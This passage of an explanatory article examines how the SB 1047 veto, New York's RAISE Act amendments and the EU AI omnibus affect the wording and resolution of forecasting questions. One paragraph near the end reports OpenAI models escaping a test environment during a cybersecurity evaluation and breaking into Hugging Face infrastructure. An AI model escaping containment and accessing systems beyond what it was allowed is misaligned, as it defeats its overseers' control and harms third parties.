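The June 2024 amendments further complicated the question while it was open. When legislators introduced the $100 million test, a trader asked how it affected the resolution. The question's writer replied that a rise in either threshold would count, but only if someone modified the legal text after passage. In the enrolled bill, the dollar threshold rose with consumer prices under a formula, and an agency could raise the computing threshold by regulation. Neither would change the text of the law, so the reply supported two readings. A trader who relied on "either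 threshold" should have thought Yes nearly certain, since consumer prices almost always rise over four or five years, while one who relied on the condition about the legal text should have waited for an amendment.

The question was still open at 53% in a copy of the page stored in December 2025, more than fourteen months after the veto. A commenter had asked the moderators to resolve it as "ambiguous".

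Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models …* also has no rule for a veto. Its writer wanted to test whether the bill would in effect ban open models that cost more than $100 million to train. If it did, developers might release many models that cost slightly less and none that cost more. The writer promised to resolve the question N/A if progress in scaling stopped, if developers found a way to combine smaller models instead, or if legislators changed the bill so much that the $100 million limit no longer mattered. A veto arguably fits the last condition. But people can count open models above and below $100 million even without the law, so someone who overlooked the "if" in the title could resolve the question No because no cluster appeared. That would look like evidence that the bill was harmless to open models, even though no developer ever had to comply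 with it.

A similar question in Manifold's list of related questions is whether an AI will do $500 million of damage before 2027, on the condition that SB 1047 is law. The damage threshold matches the bill's, but damage on that scale would be just as visible without SB 1047. The veto affected only the condition in the title, which is enough to void the whole question. Another question in the list is whether SB 1047 "or reasonably similar legislation" would pass if it went to California's voters as a ballot initiative in 2026. Newsom's veto didn't affect that condition, because an initiative doesn't need the governor's signature.

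### Prices on questions that await annulment

Before the veto, the 53% on the threshold question was an estimate of how likely lawmakers were to raise the threshold if SB 1047 became law. The possibility of annulment is what gave it this meaning. Let *p* be the price of a share that pays 1 if the answer is Yes, let *v* be a trader's own probability of Yes if the bill becomes law, and let *q* be the probability that it does. If the bill fails, the trader gets *p* back, so the expected profit on each share is

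*q* × (*v* − *p*).

A trader who believes that *v* is 80% and sees a price of 53% expects to gain 27 cents on the dollar if the bill becomes law. If the bill has an even chance of becoming law, the expected gain is 13.5 cents. Such traders buy, which moves the price towards their estimate of *v*. The chance that the bill fails reduces the expected profit but doesn't change which side to bet on.

After the veto, *q* is zero, so the expected profit from trading is zero at any price, whatever the trader believes about California's lawmakers. Trading also ties up play money until someone annuls the question, which could take until 2030. On Manifold, the price moves only when somebody trades. The clearest example is the sibling question, which stayed at 45%.

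A change in the price wouldn't make it informative either. Someone who wants their money back now can sell their Yes shares, which lowers the price for a reason unrelated to the threshold. A trader might also buy No shares in case a moderator wrongly resolves the threshold question No instead of annulling it. If the chance of that is 5% and there is no chance of a wrong Yes, a No share bought at 47 cents has an expected profit of about 2.7 cents. If many traders thought this way, the price would fall, and it would reflect how likely they think Manifold's moderators are to make a mistake.

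The frozen price is a poor record of what people believed in September 2024. Only 36 people had traded on the threshold question and six on the sibling, and some of them may have misunderstood the condition. One trader who bought No on the threshold question gave two reasons: the bill probably wouldn't pass, and if it did, there wouldn't be much time to raise the threshold before 2030. The second reason is a good one, but the first is irrelevant because failure to pass would annul the question.

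Another user had suggested a multiple-choice format, with one answer for each combination of outcomes. The writer declined, because traders would then have to estimate the bill's chances as well. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* does use this format, pairing SB 1047 with the question of whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model as open source. What looks like the earlier of two copies shows these prices:

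| | Llama 4 is open source | Llama 4 is not open source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% |
| SB 1047 doesn't become law | 71% | 21% |

From the table, the conditional probability of an open release is 50% with the law (4 out of 8) and about 77% without it (71 out of 92). The first figure is sensitive to small price changes because it comes from two small numbers. If the top left price were 5% instead of 4%, that figure would rise to 56%.

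The veto ruled out both answers in the top row and left the other two possible. In the later copy, from after Meta released the first Llama 4 models in 2025, the two impossible answers are at 0.6% each and the open release without the law is at 93%. Traders probably haven't corrected the 0.6% because doing so would lock up their play money until 2029 for almost no profit. Dividing one 0.6% by the sum of both still gives 50% for an open release under SB 1047, but this number is now as meaningless as the 53% on the threshold question. Traders still disagree about whether Maverick, a Llama 4 model that Meta has released, is the true successor to Llama 3, or whether the answer depends on a larger model called Behemoth.

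### Models that the bill would have covered

One question in Manifold's list of related questions has the opposite condition. It asks whether, "If not passed", an open-source model that SB 1047 would have covered will exist by January 1, 2027. It showed a price of 65%, at an unknown date. The word "passed" is as loose here as in the threshold question, but the phrase "would have been covered" leaves little doubt that the writer meant the bill not becoming law, so the veto met the condition. After that, the question could be resolved using only the bill's definition of a covered model. The deadline is also the first day the agency's regulation could have replaced the 10^26 threshold, so nobody has to guess what the agency would have done.

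The best test case in mid-2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it clearly the strongest open model yet when it came out in July. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), it has 2.78 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 104.2 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or about 6.25 × 10^11 operations per token for K3. Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. The rule leaves out some later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, so the real total could be higher.

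The model would also have to pass the cost test, which gets harder to meet as computing gets cheaper. The writer of the threshold question assumed that the cost of a given amount of training falls by a factor of four every two years. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in mid-2024, they would cost $25 million in mid-2026, and a developer would have to use about 4 × 10^26 to spend $100 million. K3 would have to be trained on roughly 640 trillion tokens to reach that amount, and on more after adjusting the threshold for inflation, so it almost certainly wouldn't have been a covered model. SB 53 has no cost test, so a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and $40 million to train would be a frontier model under SB 53 but not a covered model under SB 1047.

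The definition's reliance on the developer's own estimate becomes a problem for models closer to the $100 million threshold. SB 1047 would have given their developers a reason to calculate costs at cloud prices and keep the result. Without the law, they have no such reason, and they may not publish how much computing they used. Whoever resolves the question has to use outside estimates, which could differ enough to put the same model on either side of the threshold.

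A No would also be weak evidence of how capable open models had become. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of model performance, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot reports that changes in design and training gave K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous version, K2, so it needs less computing for the same ability. Carnegie Endowment similarly points out that DeepSeek's models did not reach SB 53's threshold in October 2025, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. A forecaster who wants to know when open models will become dangerous would learn more from a question about what those models can do.

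## New York's RAISE Act and amendment after signature

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, often signs a bill she wants changed instead of vetoing it, in exchange for legislative leaders' promise to revise it through a later law called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the agreed changes can range from technical corrections to a serious weakening of the law. The wording of a New York law may therefore change after the governor signs it.

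The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but didn't reach Governor Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). In the meantime, California had enacted SB 53. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that took most of its wording from SB 53 and kept a few of New York's own provisions.

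Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the end of Hochul's approval memo: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." The law firm Davis Polk calls the passage of the amendments a condition of her approval. The condition was only political, since the act she signed would have taken effect even if legislators had broken their promise to pass them.

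| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 12, 2025 | Both houses pass the RAISE Act |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the text they passed |
| January 6, 2026 | Legislators introduce the amending bills, A9449 and S8828 |
| March 11, 2026 | The second chamber passes the amendments |
| March 19, 2026 | Ninetieth day after the signature, when the original text was due to take effect |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments |
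| January 1, 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates when the amendments were passed and signed. The ninetieth day follows from the original text.

"Will the RAISE Act become law in 2025?" would have resolved Yes, while the equivalent question about SB 1047 resolved No, even though events in the two states were similar. In both, the legislature passed its own rules for frontier models, the governor objected, and the state ended up with something close to SB 53. A forecaster who correctly expected both governors to reject the text they received could still have lost points on the New York question.

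### The signed text and the amended text

The table compares the text Hochul signed in December, taken from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the text of S8828 published by the New York State Senate.

| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
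| Developers with the heaviest duties | "Large developer": has spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | "Large frontier developer": had more than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates, in the previous calendar year |
| Main term for the danger | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
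| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value |
| How the model is involved | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a serious crime committed with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading control |
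| What developers must report | "Safety incident": a critical harm, or an event such as a theft of weights that shows an increased risk of one | "Critical safety incident": harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone, or certain deception by a model |
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
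| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendments removed distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one or on its output) from the definition. They also removed the original act's strictest rule, a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

S8828 made these changes by repealing all of Article 44-B, the part of New York's General Business Law that contained the RAISE Act, and inserting a new article with the same number and name. A question that identifies the law by name still refers to the right law, but one that cites a section may now refer to the wrong provision. The penalties were in section 1422 of the signed text but are in section 1427 of the amended text, where section 1422 covers reporting. A question such as "Will New York collect a penalty under section 1422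 of the General Business Law?" would now cite a section that contains no penalties.

### Two incidents under both versions

In the earlier example, an unsupervised agent's attack on a power grid kills 70 people and causes $50 million of damage. If the model's developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and spent $300 million on training, both versions of the act cover it. The attack isn't a critical harm under the signed text, because 70 deaths is below the threshold of 100, but it is harm from a catastrophic risk under the amended text. The same is true of any single incident that kills or seriously injures 51 to 99 people. A campaign of three attacks that each kill 40 people could qualify only under the signed text, which doesn't require a single incident, because the total is 120.

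The amendment matters less for a question about reporting. The signed text also requires a developer to report a model that acts autonomously "other than at the request of a user" if this shows an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that kills 70 people without being asked to would surely qualify, so the developer would have to report the attack within 72 hours under either version. "Will a developer have to report an incident to New York?" therefore has the same answer under both versions, while "Will a critical harm occur?" and "Will a catastrophic risk materialize?" have different answers.

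How the law treats the second incident depends on revenue. A startup with $80 million in annual revenue has spent $150 million training one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It loses control of the model, which disables the safety systems at a chemical plant. Six workers are injured, and the startup tells nobody.

Under the signed text, the startup is a large developer because of how much it spent. The incident falls far short of critical harm but seems to show an increased risk of it, so the startup should have reported it and could face a penalty of up to $10 million. Under the amended text, the startup still has to report the incident because it is a frontier developer and the loss of control injured people. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, and the startup's revenue is too low for it to count as one. If its revenue were $600 million, the maximum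 penalty would be $1 million for a first violation.

The amendments required more companies to report incidents but exempted the smaller ones from penalties for failing to report. On a question like "Will New York penalize an AI developer before 2030 for failing to report an incident?", a forecaster who noticed only the broader reporting duty might raise the probability when it should probably fall.

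The revenue test also covers companies that the old test missed. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $60 million. The signed text doesn't cover the model, because it cost less than $100 million, but the amended text does. Falling computing prices will make such cases more common, as with SB 1047's cost test.

### The trap between December and March

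From December 19 to March 27, the enacted version of the RAISE Act was the one in the left-hand column of the table, though most readers of the news would have thought otherwise. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported on the day of the signing that the act set penalties of $1 million and $3 million and created an office within the Department of Financial Services. The signed text contained neither these penalties nor the office. Andrews called the agreed terms "the final text" and wrote that the law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Official announcements added to the confusion. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also presented the new office as part of "the new law".

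The question "Will any US state enact a law in 2025 with penalties of at least $10 million for frontier AI developers?" resolves Yes under the signed text. Someone relying on news coverage would have resolved it No, because journalists described the agreed terms. They had good reason to do so, since those terms were the ones likely to matter to companies.

Lawyers' summaries were often harder to use than the news because they combined the old text with the changes their writers had heard about. No public bill contained the agreed wording until January 6. The passage of Hochul's memo that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes describes the safety frameworks, the 72-hour deadline and the new office, but gives no new casualty threshold. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), dated January 2, said it was describing the law as it would stand after the amendments. It gave the correct revenue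 test, but it kept the old casualty threshold of 100 people and said New York's threshold would be higher than California's.

The table below sets some of these summaries beside the two real texts. It includes Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, another law firm's account.

| | Test for the developers covered | People killed or seriously injured | Highest penalty | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
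| Text signed in December | $100 million of computing | 100 or more | $30 million | 90th day after signature |
| Agreed amendments | $500 million in revenue | More than 50 | $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Davis Wright Tremaine | $100 million of computing | 100 or more | $3 million | "Appears" to be January 1, 2027 |
| National Law Review | $500 million in revenue | 100 or more | $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
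| Kilpatrick | Spending on computing | No figure | $3 million | July 1, 2027 |
| Berman and Oberfield | No figure | No figure | $3 million | Spring 2026 |

None of the four summaries fully matches either text. Berman and Oberfield took the effective date from the signed act and the penalties from the agreement. Kilpatrick's date of July 1, 2027 fits neither version.

Neither version of the act required annual audits by an independent third party, although Davis Wright Tremaine, National Law Review and Kilpatrick all wrote in their summaries that it did. MultiState explains that legislators had removed the requirement in an earlier amendment, before the bill passed, and AGORA's copy of the passed text doesn't include it. National Law Review added that neither Hochul's office nor the sponsors had publicly said whether the audits would survive the amendments.

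Kilpatrick's account identifies the signed bill as A6453-A, but the version that passed was A6453-B, which suggests how the mistake arose. New York adds a letter to a bill's number when it reprints the bill with amendments. This is more helpful than California's practice of keeping one number throughout, but only if people check the letter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, written after March 27, repeats the mistake by saying the amendments removed the audits and a section protecting whistleblowers. Someone resolving "Will the chapter amendments drop the RAISE Act's audit requirement?" could therefore cite Cooley for a Yes, even though the bill that passed had no such requirement.

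Some lawyers avoided these problems. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the agreed terms and warned that they weren't part of the enacted text as of January 5. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* called the two versions the "Signed Act" and the "Amended Act" and said which one it was analyzing. Question writers could use the same names.

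The RAISE Act, as first signed, was due to take effect on March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendments in S8828 on March 27, and the part that moved the effective date to January 1, 2027 applied only from that day. So the original act, with its 100-person threshold and $30 million penalties, was apparently in effect for eight days.

The gap probably made no practical difference, because nobody would expect New York to enforce duties that its governor and legislature had agreed to repeal. Cooley, Davis Polk and Wiley don't mention it in their accounts of the final version. But it could change how a forecasting question resolves. There is a good case for resolving "Will the RAISE Act take effect before July 2026?" as Yes on a literal reading, though almost any forecaster who followed the news would have answered No. A question writer who meant to ask when companies must comply could have avoided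 this problem by asking whether the act's reporting duty would bind developers on July 1.

### "As defined in the RAISE Act" on February 1, 2026

Suppose someone opened a question on February 1, 2026 about whether AI would cause "a disaster of the size defined in the RAISE Act" before 2028. The enacted law at that time defined critical harm with a threshold of 100 people. S8828 was still a bill, and its last recorded action, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, was a referral to the Ways and Means committee on January 28.

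A question with a fixed reference keeps the old definition's threshold of 100 or more. If the reference is live, the threshold is more than 50, because the amendments will have replaced the old definition by the time the question resolves. The grid attack would resolve the fixed version No and the live version Yes.

An administrator might also try to work out what the question's writer meant, but this is hard because sources described the law differently. A writer who had followed the news closely may have had the amended text in mind. One who relied on National Law Review may have pictured a law with a revenue test and a threshold of 100, which New York never enacted. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (January 2026) described the two laws as having "identical scopes", which was true of the pending amendments but not of the act Hochul had signed. Metaculus resolves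 questions by their written criteria, so the enacted definition is the stronger choice there unless the question mentions later changes.

The terms in a question can show which version of the act its writer meant. "Critical harm" and "safety incident" appear only in the signed text, and "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" only in the amended one. If the question had asked about "a critical safety incident as defined in the RAISE Act", the writer must have meant the amended version, since the enacted law didn't define that term on February 1. A strict reader could still object that the question cites a definition that didn't exist, but annulling the question would be harsh when the pending bill supplied one.

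A live reference to "critical harm" worked on February 1, but the new article doesn't define the term. The administrator would have to decide whether "catastrophic risk" replaces it. That is a natural choice, but the new term describes a risk rather than a harm, and its threshold is about half as high.

Forecasting questions can usually avoid problems with amendments by using the legal definition on the day of the incident, but the RAISE Act shows that the exact wording matters. If the grid attack happened in June 2026, no version of the act would be in effect, because the amendments postponed it until January 2027. A question that relied on "the law in force on the day of the incident" would therefore have no definition to apply. With "the most recently enacted text on the day of the incident", the amended definition would apply and the attack would count.

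### Laws that expect to be updated

A question writer can't avoid the problem by waiting until a law is final, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both provide for their own revision. California's Department of Technology has to make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, on how SB 53 defines which models count and who is a "frontier developer" or "large frontier developer." In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to make, and they expect such early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

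If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators adopt it that year, the change would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless they pass it as an urgency measure. Forecasters can therefore assume with some confidence that the threshold will remain 10^26 operations for questions that resolve by the end of 2027. For a question that runs to 2030, they have to allow for several rounds of recommendations.

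New York's process starts later, on January 1, 2028, when the new office must begin producing an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act. The legislature would still have to pass them, and the governor could negotiate another chapter amendment, so the terms of a forecasting question that refers to the Act as currently amended might change twice in one cycle.

The act authorizes the office to issue regulations and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office has no express power to alter the 10^26 threshold or the number of casualties, unlike the California agency that SB 1047 would have put in charge of its computing thresholds. But it might clarify a term the act leaves undefined, such as "serious injury". If a factory accident caused by an AI system kills 30 people and breaks the arms of 25 others, the incident passes 50 only if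 a broken arm is a serious injury. A regulation defining the term could change the answer to a question about catastrophic risk without any change to the statute. A question writer who wants a fixed reference to the act should say whether it includes regulations.

Even under a fixed reference, the number of companies covered can rise or fall without any official action. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. A model can also cross the threshold after its release, as Cooley points out, because both states count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer adds another 2 × 10^25.

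The two states' definitions could also diverge. New York copied California's wording into its own law instead of referring to SB 53, so if California changed a threshold, New York's would stay the same. At the end of 2026, a question can use the phrase "catastrophic risk as defined in SB 53 and the RAISE Act" because the two definitions are nearly identical. By 2029, an incident could meet California's definition but not New York's. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, so "the state definition" in a question could now refer to any of three laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

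### Changes since March 2026

New York doesn't appear to have amended the RAISE Act again by mid-November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published on November 12, quotes the codified law at length, and the wording matches S8828 on the casualty threshold, deadlines and penalties. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), on November 17 the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, which was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. However, according to the announcement that Bot Mutiny quotes, Hochul would keep looking for ways to build on the act.

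SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, seems to have kept its original text too. California's legislators passed separate laws instead. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 and SB 813 set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI, with independent organizations doing the verification. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The question "Will SB 53 require audits by 2027?" would therefore probably resolve No, while a question about whether California would enact any law on AI audits would resolve Yes.

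Governor Newsom has also acted without changing SB 53. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations for AI. Other laws he signed that month affect particular risks that SB 53 mentions only in general terms. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that one of these laws requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. This law could lower the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, and so lower the right forecast for a question based on SB 53's definition, without changing that definition.

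New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened a portal on November 10 where large frontier developers must register by January 1. The act requires the office to publish a list of developers that have filed their disclosure statements, so outsiders should be able to check the answer to a question like "Will a given company appear on New York's list by July 2027?"

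Questions about incidents are harder to check, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official figures will come in the office's annual report, which it doesn't have to produce until 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the annual report covers every critical safety incident the office has reviewed, so its total may include some that no developer reported. If New York ever accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, developers will have to send the office copies of their federal reports, so New York's count is less likely than California's to fall to zero if companies start reporting to the federal government instead.

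## Delay and replacement in the EU and Colorado

New York rewrote the duties in its RAISE Act. The EU's AI omnibus also rewrote a few duties in the AI Act, but it affects forecasting questions mainly through the dates it moved and the dates it left unchanged. Colorado postponed its AI Act, then replaced it before the new effective date.

### How the EU moved its deadline

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, on companies that develop or market "high-risk" AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). Stand-alone high-risk systems are classified by their uses, which are listed in Annex III and include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Product-embedded high-risk systems are part of products, such as medical devices or toys, that the safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The original act set a start date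 of August 2, 2026 for the duties on stand-alone systems and August 2, 2027 for those on product-embedded systems.

The technical standards for complying were late. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other help. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties would have started at most six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the help was available. Even if the standards were still missing, the duties would have started by December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for embedded ones.

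If the Commission had confirmed the standards on January 15, 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started that July. If it had made no decision by June 2, 2027, the December end date would have applied, because six months' notice would no longer have ended before then. The Commission explained this in slides for national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The slides also list the Commission's own guidelines among the kinds of help that could count. The answer to a question about the starting date would therefore have depended partly on how fast standards bodies worked and partly on whether the Commission thought its own guidelines were good enough.

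The Council and the Parliament both rejected this mechanism and kept only the two end dates. A forecaster who predicted December 2, 2027 because they expected the standards to be late got the right date, but their reasoning was slightly off because the date no longer depended on when the standards were ready.

Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026 but failed to reach one because they disagreed about Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament had proposed taking all the product laws listed in that annex out of the AI Act's direct regime, so that AI requirements would reach those products through their own safety laws. The final text does this only for machinery. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, which left both institutions 87 days to adopt, sign and publish the text before August 2.

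The EU met the deadline partly because of a short clause at the end of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on July 24. The clause brought the regulation into force three days after publication instead of the usual twenty. Under the twenty-day rule, it would have entered into force on August 13, and the old high-risk duties would have applied for eleven days. A forecaster who followed only the June votes could have missed how much depended on this clause.

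The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can recognize it as artificial. The Commission and the Council wanted to give systems already on the market until February 2, 2027, while the Parliament preferred November 2, 2026. The talks settled on December 2, 2026, which, as Cuatrecasas points out, matches neither date. A multiple-choice question with one option for each negotiating position would have had no correct answer unless it also included "another date".

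### What moved and what stayed

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk rules, stand-alone systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules, product-embedded systems | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, newer systems | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
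| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI; labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing of AI | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The act's general application date also did not change. Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* reproduces the amended provision, which still applies the act from August 2, 2026, with listed exceptions. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) therefore advises companies to determine whether they are a provider or a deployer and which provision covers their system, then look up the date for each obligation, a method question writers can also use.

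Summaries of the changes are mostly reliable on the first two rows of the table and less reliable on the later rows. Future of Privacy Forum describes the marking duty as postponed to December 2, but Lewis Silkin (2026) correctly says that the extra time applies only to systems on the market before August 2. A company that launched a chatbot on August 10 had to mark its output from the first day. Cooley lists August 2, 2030 as a new deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use, but that date was already in the original act.

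If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date for that kind of system, the high-risk rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. The regulation's recitals, in Future of Life Institute's copy, apply this exemption to a whole type and model. A company that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical units in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. So "Will most hiring systems sold in the EU comply with the high-risk rules by the end of 2028?" could resolve No without anybody breaking the law.

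Because of the split dates, the earlier question about a fine within a year of the day the high-risk duties begin to apply now has two possible deadlines. The deadline is either December 2, 2028 or August 2, 2029, depending on the class of system. The omnibus also made the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only supervisor for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the only fine comes from the AI Office, a strict reader would resolve the question No, because no EU country imposed it.

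### Article 73 without any high-risk systems

Questions about harm depend more on incident reports than on compliance dates. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It is hard to tell from the regulation whether this duty was postponed.

The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*), and none of the exceptions in Article 113 mentions that chapter. Read on its own, Article 73 has therefore applied since August 2, 2026.

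But Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the test for what is high-risk is in Article 6, which is postponed. In slides from December 2025, the Commission concluded that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties elsewhere in the act may formally apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides covered the proposal rather than the final regulation, and their example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But the same reasoning applies to Article 73, and the final regulation postpones the same three sections as the proposal.

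*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 as the dates when serious-incident reporting will begin for the two classes of system.

*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, instead lists Article 73, the duty to report incidents, as applicable from August 2, 2026 to systems embedded in many regulated products, and describes the omnibus as bringing this duty forward. This reading has a basis in the text. The original Article 113 delayed Article 6(1), the test for embedded systems, until August 2027 together with "the corresponding obligations" in the rest of the act. The new wording delays only the three sections, so the corresponding obligations lost their later date. For a medical device's AI, the omnibus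 on paper moved the reporting duty a year earlier and the rule that makes the AI high-risk a year later.

The tracker is probably right about the formal date, but wrong if it means that companies must already file reports. The argument from Article 6 and the exemption for existing systems in Article 111 each imply that no provider has to make an Article 73 report before December 2, 2027. The exemption covers the whole regulation, not just the three postponed sections. Any embedded system on sale in late 2026 reached the market before the high-risk date of August 2028, so the regulation will apply to its operators only if they significantly change its design from that date on.

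The two readings would still resolve some questions differently. "Will Article 73 apply by the end of 2026?" should resolve Yes, because the criteria cover only application and Article 113 sets the date. "Will any company be legally required to report an incident under Article 73 by the end of 2026?" should resolve No. Someone who wrote the first question almost certainly wanted to know whether any company would have to report incidents by then.

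The omnibus didn't change the separate duty that Article 55 places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, although the AI Office could enforce it only from August 2026. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), an Italian site's copy of draft guidance on Article 73, distinguishes that article's duty from the one in Article 55. Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers following the code should set up ways of tracking incidents before one happens. The Commission published a reporting form for these models in November 2025.

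In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. They argue that the act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

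### Will the high-risk rules apply by August 2, 2026?

Three sample questions show what the delay does and doesn't settle. The simplest is "Will the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply by August 2, 2026?" It resolves No, but small changes in the wording give other answers:

| Wording | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Will the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems apply by August 2, 2026? | No |
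| Will the AI Act generally apply by August 2, 2026? | Yes, since the general date didn't move |
| Will any part of the act's chapter on high-risk systems apply by then? | Yes: Section 4, on the bodies that assess systems, has applied since August 2025 |
| Will the EU agree to postpone the high-risk rules by May 31, 2026? | Yes if a political deal counts, No if it takes a law |
| Will a law postponing the high-risk rules enter into force by August 2, 2026? | Yes, with six days to spare |

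A headline such as "EU delays AI Act" is accurate enough for a newspaper, but it is consistent with every row of this table. Mondaq published a warning to companies not to be misled by such headlines, because most of the transparency duties kept their date. Someone relying on a headline would resolve the second question incorrectly, and would still have to decide what the writer of the fourth question meant by "agree".

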